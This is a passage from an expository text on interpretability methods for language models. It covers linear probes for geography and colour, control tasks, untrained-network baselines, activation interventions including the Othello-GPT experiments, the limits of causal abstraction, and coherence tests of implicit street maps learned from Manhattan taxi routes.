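Barenholtz made the test harder by holding out whole continents. The probe on Llama-2-7B then scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than guessing the average. When the Americas were held out, the typical longitude error there was more than 150 degrees. The model may still have a map, because the probe had to predict longitudes outside the range it was fitted to, and a linear probe does that badly if the model's layout is curved. Barenholtz also tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. The failure still weakens the argument from held-out places, because in an ordinary split nearly every held-out place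 has neighbours in the fitting set.

Another of Barenholtz's results supports Gurnee and Tegmark. Barenholtz subtracted from the activations everything a linear formula could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe's overall score was close to zero, as expected, but within countries its predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.55 and with true longitude at 0.53. So Llama-2-7B's activations carry some information about location beyond what country labels can explain, though much less than the headline score suggests.

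### Colour terms

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, had already looked for a map of colour, which text can describe but can't show. They started from 330 colour chips that 51 English speakers had named. For the true values, they used coordinates in CIELAB, which gives each colour a lightness, a position between red and green, and a position between blue and yellow. Distances in CIELAB approximate how different two colours look to people.

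They tested three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on the 18 most common colour terms. In one version, they put each term into the same 366 template sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the activations, so that differences between terms could not come from the surrounding words.

Their first method needs no probe. For every pair of terms, they calculated how similar the activations were and how similar the colours were, then checked whether the pairs fell in the same order on both measures. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, reached 0.24 for BERT with the template sentences and 0.33 for RoBERTa with the bare words. The correlations were no longer significant when they shuffled the colours, so the similarity is probably real, though modest. It also doesn't require a language model, since fastText, a set of fixed word vectors,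 reached 0.23.

Their second method was a linear probe that predicted the CIELAB coordinates of each chip. They scored it by the variance it explained, minus the variance it explained after they shuffled the coordinates among the chips. The best scores with template sentences were 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA. The design inflates these scores, which look much stronger than the rankings.

Abdou and colleagues gave each color chip an activation by averaging the activations of the terms people had used for it, weighted by how many people had used each. If 30 people called a chip blue and 21 called it purple, its activation was 30/51 of the one for "blue" plus 21/51 of the one for "purple". The human judgments were therefore already part of the probe's input. With only 18 terms and hundreds of dimensions, a linear probe can generally assign any coordinates to each term, so even random vectors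 for the 18 terms could score well. Only the penalty on large weights makes some activations work better than others.

This would explain why simple counts of which words occur together scored between 0.70 and 0.72, and fastText scored 0.72. Shuffling doesn't reveal the problem, because it also destroys the link between people's names for the chips and the true colours. The problem doesn't affect the first method, so that method's result is better evidence even though it is weaker.

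### Circles, curves and the outer world

More recent studies examine the shape that activations form as well as the values that a probe can recover from them. A linear probe that numbers the months from 1 to 12 has to put December and January at opposite ends of a line. In the activations of language models, the months instead form a circle. Along two suitable directions, month *t* lies near

(cos(2π*t*/12), sin(2π*t*/12))

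which puts December next to January. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, find this circle both in language models and in simpler word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. Years form a rippled curve. The ripples come from faster waves added to a slow one, and each further wave lets a probe date a year more precisely.

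Longitude is also a loop, as *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) points out, so a probe that outputs a single number treats 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west as 358 degrees apart instead of 2. The paper recovered approximate positions, but not precise coordinates, from a current embedding model. Probes can also recover positions that a text describes. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) did this with invented arrangements of objects.

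In *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, concludes from results like these that networks are "full of structure that reflects the structure of the outer world". Its examples include months and years in language models, colours arranged by hue, saturation and lightness in image models, and the tree of life laid out on a curved surface in a model trained on genomes.

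The evidence for this claim is good if "reflects" means structural correspondence, but the examples don't show that the states are about months or species. Goodfire's own explanation is that neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, so the cycle of the months leaves traces in text, and training makes the model reproduce them. Karkada and colleagues derive the circle mathematically from such patterns in text. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the derivation to more general symmetries.

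Goodfire also reports a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end to "wire" at the other. Its geometry is as orderly as that of the months, but it represents how words sound. An orderly curve therefore doesn't show whether it reflects a property of the outside world or of language.

### Random labels and selectivity

A probe may also succeed because it is powerful enough to memorise the answers. Suppose a probe classifies cities mentioned in news sentences as north or south of the 40th parallel, and gets 95% of the held-out sentences right. The researchers then toss a coin for each city, label every mention of that city with the result, and fit the same kind of probe to these labels. This second probe gets 90% of the held-out sentences right. The model has no information about the coin tosses, so the probe must have memorised each city's result, which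 it could do because the same cities appear in the fitting sentences and the held-out ones.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, call the version with random labels a control task and define selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. Here selectivity is 95 − 90, or 5 points, so the 95% is almost no evidence either way about whether the model arranges cities by latitude. If a weaker probe on the same activations scored 93% on the real labels and 55% on the random ones, its selectivity would be 38 points, which would be much better evidence that the model does.

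Hewitt and Liang tested this by training probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 parts of speech a word was. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random part of speech.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
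| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was the most accurate by a tenth of a point, but it could learn almost any labelling. Cutting it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy and more than tripled its selectivity. Penalizing large weights also helped, as did using less training data in the part-of-speech task. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably help.

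Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks more informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer than on the first (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

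*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label every time, whereas in real sentences it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best strategy for the control task is then pure memorisation, so the paper considers it a poor match for the task it is supposed to check. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.5% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, which penalises complicated probes.

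These disputes matter less for maps of the world. Each place name appears only once in Gurnee and Tegmark's data, so a probe that memorised shuffled coordinates could not predict those of a new name. Control tasks are most useful where items repeat or the labels come in sequences. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes read the running state of small logical tasks, such as whether a count is odd or even. With the real labels, they were almost perfect on the odd-or-even task. When the researchers moved whole sequences of labels to other inputs, average accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, which is chance.

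### Untrained networks

A probe may also score well just because the network is large. A large network turns each input into thousands of activations. These differ between inputs even when the network is untrained and its weights are random, so some combination of them may happen to follow latitude. To find out how much of the score depends on the network's training, researchers fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network.

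*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property if it has enough random features. In the paper's simulation, an untrained network with about 100 units was enough for nearly perfect predictions.

They then tested real image models on drawings of people and animals, using probes to recover the figures' positions. For a version of Meta's DINOv3, *R*² averaged 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained one. But their fixed penalty on large probe weights disadvantaged the untrained network, whose *R*² rose to 0.66 with a better-chosen penalty. Training clearly helped, but much less than comparing 0.88 with zero would suggest.

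They also reversed the probe and found that the positions predicted 18% of the variation in the trained network's activations and 2% in the untrained network's. Training had therefore made position much more prominent, though it still left most of the variation unexplained. When they fitted a probe to drawings in one style and tested it on drawings in another, its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.65, compared with 0.23 for the untrained network. They suggest running the same tests on published probes of space and time in language models.

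For language models, Barenholtz provides a different baseline, the activation before the first layer, which is just the trained vector for the last token of the name. In Llama-2-7B, a probe on this vector reached 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, so more than half of the final score was available before the model had combined the parts of the name.

Features that researchers find without labels need the same check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A second language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature was active.

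In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only when each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the scores were similar because a random network still receives the same vector whenever "Cairo" appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word. A description of that feature will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about the city.

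However, features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. A feature that is active for both "Cairo" and "the capital of Egypt" would be better evidence of learning than a high score for its description. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline. This baseline would probably also have exposed the problem with the colour probe, since an untrained network gives the 18 terms random vectors.

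### Which property the probe has found

A probe that passes all of these checks shows that information about a property is available in a particular format, at a particular layer, for the kinds of items tested. The format matters because later layers can easily use a property that a weighted sum recovers, but may not be able to use one that only a large nonlinear probe can extract. For places worldwide, Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probes scored 0.93 on Llama-2-70B and their linear probes scored 0.91, so a weighted sum recovered nearly all the information they found.

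As Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, being able to read information from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Finding out whether it does requires interventions like those on Othello-GPT, a model trained on the moves of a board game.

A probe also cannot show which of several correlated properties it has found. High selectivity does not resolve this, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, takes it to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the target property. Suppose a model's activations tracked only winter temperature, which correlates with latitude. A latitude probe would still do well on new cities, fail on random labels and outperform a probe on an untrained network. Probes for truth have the same weakness, since true statements are also often the ones that people repeat.

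Researchers can separate correlated properties by testing a probe on cases where one property doesn't predict the other. Quito is almost on the equator, but it is so high in the Andes that its average temperature is close to San Francisco's. A probe that reads latitude should place Quito near 0 degrees, while one that reads temperature should place it closer to San Francisco's latitude of 38 degrees. The result for one city could be a coincidence, so the test needs many places like Quito, none of them used to fit the probe.

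## Changing a model's internal states to test whether it uses them

A successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains why with the example of block letters thrown into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument might recover the word they spell from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with that information. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers remove part of an activation, add a vector to it, or replace some of it with an activation from another input, and then check how the model's output changes.

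### Ablation

Ablation means switching off a neuron, a layer or a direction and measuring what the model can no longer do. To ablate a direction *v*, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

*h′* = *h* − ((*h*·*v*) / (*v*·*v*)) *v*

In the toy model with three-entry activations, the latitude direction is (2, −1, 1). Ablating it changes Cairo's activation from (2, 1, 2) to about (0.3, 1.8, 1.2), and the probe's prediction falls from 30 to 5. After ablation, the probe also predicts 5 for Oslo and Nairobi, because only its constant *b* is left.

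If the model uses this direction for latitude, disrupting the direction should make the model worse at questions that depend on latitude, such as how long a midsummer day lasts, but not much worse at others, such as which river runs through Cairo. The comparison matters because damage to a network often makes it worse at many things at once.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, removed feedforward layers, which process each position in the text separately, and compared the effect on two versions of a task. In the first, the model had to repeat a colour word from the prompt. In the second, it had to give the word with a capital letter, which didn't appear in that form in the prompt. Removing 24 of these layers from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, reduced accuracy by 17% in the first version and by 73% in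 the second, where almost every answer was then wrong. The layers therefore seem to matter mainly for answers that the model can't copy from the prompt, though this doesn't show what any of them represents.

Ablation can introduce false information as well as delete information. In the toy model, it gives every city a latitude of 5 degrees, so the model may answer as if all cities were near the equator, not as if their latitudes were unknown. When ablation has no effect, the result is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or later layers may make up for the damage.

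Iterative nullspace projection removes some of these extra copies. Researchers fit a linear probe, remove the direction it uses, fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until no linear probe can recover the property. Millière and Buckner describe how Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues adapted this method to test whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses. In "the keys that the man holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", which is outside the clause "that the man holds". If BERT uses the boundaries correctly, it should make more agreement errors when its internal states are edited to mark the verb's position as inside the clause, and fewer when they are edited to mark it as outside. This is a better test than plain deletion because linguistic theory predicts an improvement as well as a decline, and random damage would rarely improve agreement.

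### Adding a vector

If a model uses the direction that moved Cairo from 30 to 60 degrees in the toy example, adding the vector should change its answers as a higher latitude would. Larger additions should have larger effects, at least up to a point, and subtracting the vector should have the opposite effect.

A vector can also change answers by making certain words more likely, whatever the question. Suppose the edited model gives Cairo a longer day in June. The vector may have moved Cairo north in the model's representation, or it may only have made large numbers more likely. Asking about December helps separate these explanations, because a city farther north has shorter winter days, while a bias towards large numbers would increase the day length the model gives in both months.

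### Swapping activations between two inputs

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, researchers replace part of the model's activity on one input with its activity on another. In an example from Millière and Buckner, researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but insert the saved activation at one place in the network. If the model now answers "Paris", the inserted activation contains something the model uses to choose its answer.

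The result doesn't show what that something is. At an early layer it may be the country's identity, and at a late layer it may be only the word "Paris", ready for output. Swapping a whole activation also carries over everything else that differs between the prompts, so researchers often swap only the part along one direction. In the toy model, replacing Cairo's position along the latitude direction with Oslo's gives (4, 0, 3), the same activation that adding the vector produced. A model that uses this direction for latitude should then describe Norwegian daylight but still place the city in Egypt and on the Nile.

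### Othello-GPT

The best-known intervention experiment uses a board game, where researchers can calculate exactly what the model should do after an edit. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs on the board, which the lists don't include.

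The model had eight layers and activations with 512 entries. Its input was a list of moves such as E3, D3, C4, with one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc (the other four start with discs on them). The tokens were arbitrary, so nothing in them indicated that B4 is next to C4. Li and colleagues trained the model to predict the next move in 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. They trained another copy on games from human championships.

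They then counted how often each model's top prediction was an illegal move in games it had not been trained on. The rate was 0.01% for the model trained on random games and 5.17% for the one trained on championship games. An untrained copy predicted illegal moves 93.29% of the time.

Memorised games don't explain this success. When Li and colleagues trained a model without any games that open with C4, which make up about a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was only 0.02%. They concede that some board positions probably recur in different games. But a model that had memorised which moves are legal in each position would still have to work out the position from the moves.

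The researchers fitted one probe for each of the 64 squares to predict whether that square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20.4% of squares, hardly better than linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26.2% for the untrained network.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations:

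1. They ran the model on part of a game and read the board from its activations with the nonlinear probes.
2. They chose a target board that differed in one square, for example with a black disc in place of a white one.
3. They adjusted the activation in small steps until the probes read the target board.
4. They ran the next layer, adjusted its activation in the same way, and continued to the last layer.
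5. They compared the model's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the target board.

Each adjustment in the third step had the form

*x′* = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *x* is the activation, *L* measures how far the probes' reading is from the target board, and α sets the size of the step. This is how engineers usually train a network, except that here the activation changes and the weights stay fixed.

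The researchers repeated the edit at several layers because later layers also draw on earlier positions in the move list, which still carry information about the original board. In one example, the edited square went back to its old colour at the next layer, and the change lasted only when they edited several layers.

The researchers tested 1,000 edits and counted as mistakes both the legal moves that the model left out and the illegal moves that it included. The unedited model made an average of 2.23 mistakes per case when judged against the target board, and the edited model made 0.22, so at least 78% of the edited cases had no mistakes. The Gradient's account of the experiment gives a lower average for the edited model, 0.12.

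These results are strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board, because the researchers adjusted the activations only until the probes decoded a different board, not to produce particular moves. The rest of the network then produced moves that suited the new board. If the probes had been decoding a by-product that the network didn't use, the moves would probably have stayed the same or become disordered.

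A harder version of the test used boards that no legal game could reach, such as one with two separate groups of discs. The edited model made 0.18 mistakes per case on average, and the unedited model made 1.76. Li and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that the model tracked only the sequence of moves and the probes translated that sequence into a board. Since no legal sequence leads to these boards, the edited model could not have been continuing one it had identified.

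The same kind of edit can also show which squares matter for a prediction. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time and recorded how much less likely a given move became. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about which moves are good.

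### "Mine" and "yours"

When Li and colleagues used linear probes to edit the model's internal states, its predictions ended up further from the target board than with no edit at all. They concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the probe's labels. A linear probe for "black", "white" and "empty" classified at best about 75% of squares correctly. A linear probe on the same model reached 99.6% with the labels "mine" (the colour of the player about to move), "yours" and "empty".

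The invented values below show how the choice of labels can make such a difference. Suppose one direction in the activations records who owns the disc on F5.

| Player to move | Disc on F5 | Owner | Position along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
| Black | White | Yours | −1 |
| White | Black | Yours | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | +1 |

A linear probe can read a disc's owner directly but not its colour, because black discs are at +1 on half of the turns and at −1 on the other half. Adding the turn as an input doesn't help, since no weighted sum of owner and turn separates black discs from white ones. A nonlinear probe can reverse the sign whenever white is to move, which is probably how the original probes succeeded. The linear probe's 75% accuracy probably comes mostly from telling empty squares from occupied ones.

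With the new labels, a much simpler edit worked. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own. The model then made an average of 0.10 mistakes per case, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc from the board reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes of Othello-GPT work better with "my piece" labels than with colour labels. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) uses a different method to test whether other models trained on Othello moves, including Llama-2 and Mistral, also learn the layout of the board.

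The model predicts Othello moves for both sides, and the same rule applies to each, so it needs to represent which discs belong to the player about to move. People tend to think of the discs as black and white instead. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can project their own preconceptions onto a model, and illustrate this with gravity, which weakens with the square of distance. If a neuron in a physics model tracked the square of the distance between two objects, one researcher might call it a nonlinear representation of distance and another a linear representation of squared distance.

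A failed probe or edit may therefore reflect the researchers' choice of labels. The success of "mine" shows that ownership is the form in which later layers can easily use the information. This is supported by the finding that some parts of the network use only the current player's earlier moves and others use only the opponent's. The model may still have information about colour, since colour can be worked out from ownership and whose turn it is.

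Nanda and colleagues also found that the model's representation of the board is only part of how it chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, the model often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board can be read. They suggest that it may have a simpler method for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the board representation still worked in late positions, with 0.112 mistakes per case compared with 1.988 without the edit. A successful intervention shows that a state contributes to the output, but other parts of the network may contribute too.

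### Models trained on ordinary text

If Cairo were farther north, a language model should change more of its answers than anyone could list, so interventions on models trained on ordinary text usually test a narrower prediction. Merullo and colleagues looked for the step by which GPT2-Medium, a small model from OpenAI, gets from a country to its capital. They applied the model's final step, which turns activations into words, to the output of each of its 24 layers. When the prompt asked for the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onward.

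They saved the vector that the feedforward part of layer 19 had added during a prompt about Poland, and inserted it while the model was continuing a meaningless pattern of words, "table mug free China". "Beijing" became the top prediction, although the pattern has nothing to do with capitals. The vector therefore can't simply have contained the word "Warsaw". It seems to have supplied the step from a country to its capital.

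The effect was much less reliable across all the countries tested. On average, the correct capital rose from about 10th place among the model's predictions to about 3rd, and it became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect, perhaps because the model only weakly associated some rarely mentioned countries with their capitals. Sometimes the vector produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model, though Merullo and colleagues note that the best place to insert the vector may differ between models.

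*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar vector that works in ordinary sentences. With the vector added, GPT-J continued a sentence about a visit to Mongolia with "Ulaanbaatar", and one about Belarus with "Minsk". These examples alone are weak evidence, since a sentence about visiting a country may mention its capital anyway. The paper therefore also compares the edited model's accuracy with the unedited model's.

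These vectors show that a model can use a general step from countries to capitals, but they don't show whether that step concerns the countries or their names. Merullo and colleagues found a vector of the same kind that capitalises a word, turning "brown" into "Brown". It produced the right word in 53.5% of cases, more often than the vector for capital cities did. Capitalisation is a matter of spelling, so this kind of mechanism doesn't require states that are about anything beyond words.

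After finding that linear probes could read the arrangement of objects described in a text, Tehenan and colleagues added directions for six spatial relations to the activations of a three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model. They then asked the model where an object was and counted an edit as successful if the answer contained the intended word.

| Intended relation | Successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|
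| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Overall, 74.3% of the edits succeeded. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" was harder because the phrase spans several tokens, but this can't explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse. In the full activations, the directions for "in front" and "behind" were also nowhere near opposite, though they should be in a consistent map of space. But "above" and "below" were far from exact opposites too, and edits with them always worked.

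The researchers conclude that the model uses its spatial representation when it generates text. Their test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because they added each vector just before the model answered, then looked for the matching word. A vector that only made the word "above" more likely would have passed. A stronger test would ask a question whose answer depends on the position but uses different words, such as whether a cup would get wet if the table were in the rain. If the edit changes the model's representation of the cup from under the table to on top of it, the answer should change from no to yes.

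All of these models are small or old by the standards of 2026, so the success rates say little about current systems.

### Effects that the intervention creates

An edit can produce an activation that would never occur when the model processes text. In the toy model, adding ten times the latitude vector to Cairo's activation gives (22, −9, 12), from which the probe reads a latitude of 330 degrees. The network's response to this activation is weak evidence of how it normally handles latitude. Even if it describes endless snow, as the latitude hypothesis might suggest, that may only be how it responds to extreme inputs. Millière and Buckner therefore require that the change in behaviour fit the supposed content and not be explainable as the effect of merely disturbing the network.

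An intervention can be informative even when it produces unusual activations. Some of the Othello edits deliberately gave the model a board state that no game could produce, and its predictions then matched the moves that would be legal on that board. A network that the edit had merely disrupted would be unlikely to predict those moves.

Researchers can change a model's output by swapping the part of an activation that lies along one direction, even when the model doesn't normally use that direction to carry the information. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this illusion, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites their work among the challenges to interventions of this kind.

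An invented network whose activations have two entries shows how this can happen. Northern cities have the activation (1, 0) and southern cities have (−1, 0), so the first entry tracks the hemisphere perfectly. Later layers don't use that entry, though, and get the hemisphere from another part of the network. The second entry is 0 for every city, but a positive value there would make later layers produce the answer "north".

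Suppose researchers shift a southern city's activation along (1, 1), a direction that mixes the two entries, until its position in that direction matches a northern city's. The activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers "north" because the second entry is now positive. A probe along this direction also separates northern from southern cities. The probe and the intervention both succeed even though the network never uses the first entry and the second never carries information about any city.

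Swapping each entry separately would expose the illusion. Swapping the first gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the output of later layers, and swapping the second changes nothing because both cities have 0 there. In a real network, researchers can split a direction into the part that the next layer reads and the part that it ignores, and test each separately.

### Maps that fit any network

Some researchers want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, a stronger claim than that it uses one feature. For Othello, the algorithm might first work out the state of the board and then list the legal moves. According to the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if their states can be matched so that corresponding interventions on each have the same effects. If changing F5 from white to black in the algorithm makes G5 legal, the corresponding change to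 the network's activations should make it predict G5.

To find the corresponding change, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function φ that rewrites an activation in new coordinates. They replace the coordinates assigned to a step of the algorithm with those from another input, reverse the map, and run the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

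Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would do at that step, and select an activation that leads to the required output. The map would then be performing the algorithm's computation, just as a powerful probe can compute an answer that the model never computed.

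They also showed this in experiments. One task was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They could also align the algorithm with the smallest models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task even after training.

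Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this problem, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. A strict limit may therefore miss what the network does, but the test is worthless without any limit, which Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy. This suggests that researchers could compare the complexity of the maps needed for trained and untrained networks, though there is no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy.

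This objection applies less to the Othello results than to many studies of causal abstraction, where researchers fit the map so that their swaps produce the right outputs. A flexible map can then succeed on any network. The Othello researchers fitted their probes only to the state of the board, so the model's predicted moves were an independent check. Nanda and colleagues also used linear probes and a single addition at each layer, which leaves little room for the edit itself, rather than the network, to produce the result.

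### Use without reference

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers often present evidence of association as evidence of cause. It sorts claims by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation: association, intervention and counterfactuals. A claim about how a model represents latitude could be on any of these rungs.

| Rung | Claim | Evidence needed |
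|---|---|---|
| Association | Latitude can be read from the activation | A probe that succeeds on new cities |
| Intervention | Changing the latitude direction changes answers about daylight | Edits to many inputs, compared with no edit and with other edits |
| Counterfactual | The model would have given a different answer about Cairo if this state had been different | The same input run again with only that state changed |

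In the paper's notation, a claim about intervention compares *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)), the probability of an output *y* when researchers set the activation *h* to a new value *h̃*, with the ordinary probability *p*(*y*). The "do" means that researchers set the value of *h* rather than observe inputs for which *h* already has that value. Among observed inputs, cities with activations that indicate a northern location also tend to have cold winters and European names, but an edit can change only one direction in the activation.

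Even the right kind of evidence may fit more than one explanation. The paper uses "identifiability" for the question of whether the evidence rules out all but one. Sutter and colleagues cite a finding that several different algorithms can fit the same network, each passing its own intervention tests.

These tests do even less to determine what a state is about. Suppose the lists of moves given to Othello-GPT had recorded a grid of red and green lamps that switched one another's colours by exactly the rules of Othello. The lists would have been identical, so training could have produced the same weights, and every edit would then have had the same effect. But the states would have been about lamps, if they were about anything, and no experiment inside the network could have revealed the difference.

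A program generated the 20 million games used in the experiment, so there were no physical discs. The edits to Othello-GPT's internal states show convincingly that it uses a state with the structure of a board. But the edits don't establish whether that state is about a board, the program's record of one, or nothing outside the network.

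## Testing internal coherence, and why coherence does not fix reference

Probes and edits usually test one property at a time, but a model with an accurate map of Egypt would also need to give consistent answers. If it places Luxor south of Cairo and Aswan south of Luxor, it should describe the trip from Cairo to Aswan as running south, however the question is worded. A model could pass a latitude probe and still answer such questions inconsistently. Researchers test for coherence by comparing a model's behaviour in situations that the supposed map treats as the same.

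### A street map from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took pickup and drop-off points from records of taxi rides in Manhattan. They computed routes through the street network, which has 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained language models from scratch, one on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and another on random walks.

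The models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

However, legal next moves are weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different positions may allow the same next move, and the same hundred moves after that, before a move is legal in one but not the other.

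Their own tests therefore use longer continuations. If two routes bring a taxi to the same corner with the same destination, the same onward routes are possible after both, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations. The compression score is the share of such pairs for which it does. If two routes end at different corners, some onward routes must be possible from one corner and not from the other. Distinction recall is the share of these onward routes that the model also allows from only the correct corner. Distinction precision is the share of the onward routes the model allows from only one corner that are in fact possible from only that corner.

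| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression score is strict. A continuation counted as allowed if the model gave each turn a probability above 1%, and a pair of equivalent routes failed if even one continuation was allowed after one route but not the other. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other could be enough to fail the pair. Still, a probe that finds the right intersection 91% of the time seems much weaker evidence of a map when the model treats only a tenth of equivalent routes alike.

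Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the model trained on random walks. Their procedure kept the true intersections and added a false street only when a route could not be drawn without one. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random departures from a correct map.

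The researchers used detours to test how the incoherence affected performance. When they replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half of its turns, even though it was the model with the impossible flyovers. A model can therefore score badly on coherence and still handle many unfamiliar situations.

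The same tests gave a mixed result for Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games, which had given the best results when its internal board was edited, did well on compression and distinction. The version trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board. General language models also did poorly on these tests when given seating puzzles with three people and three chairs. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was only 0.21, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. These eight models are now several generations old.

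### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

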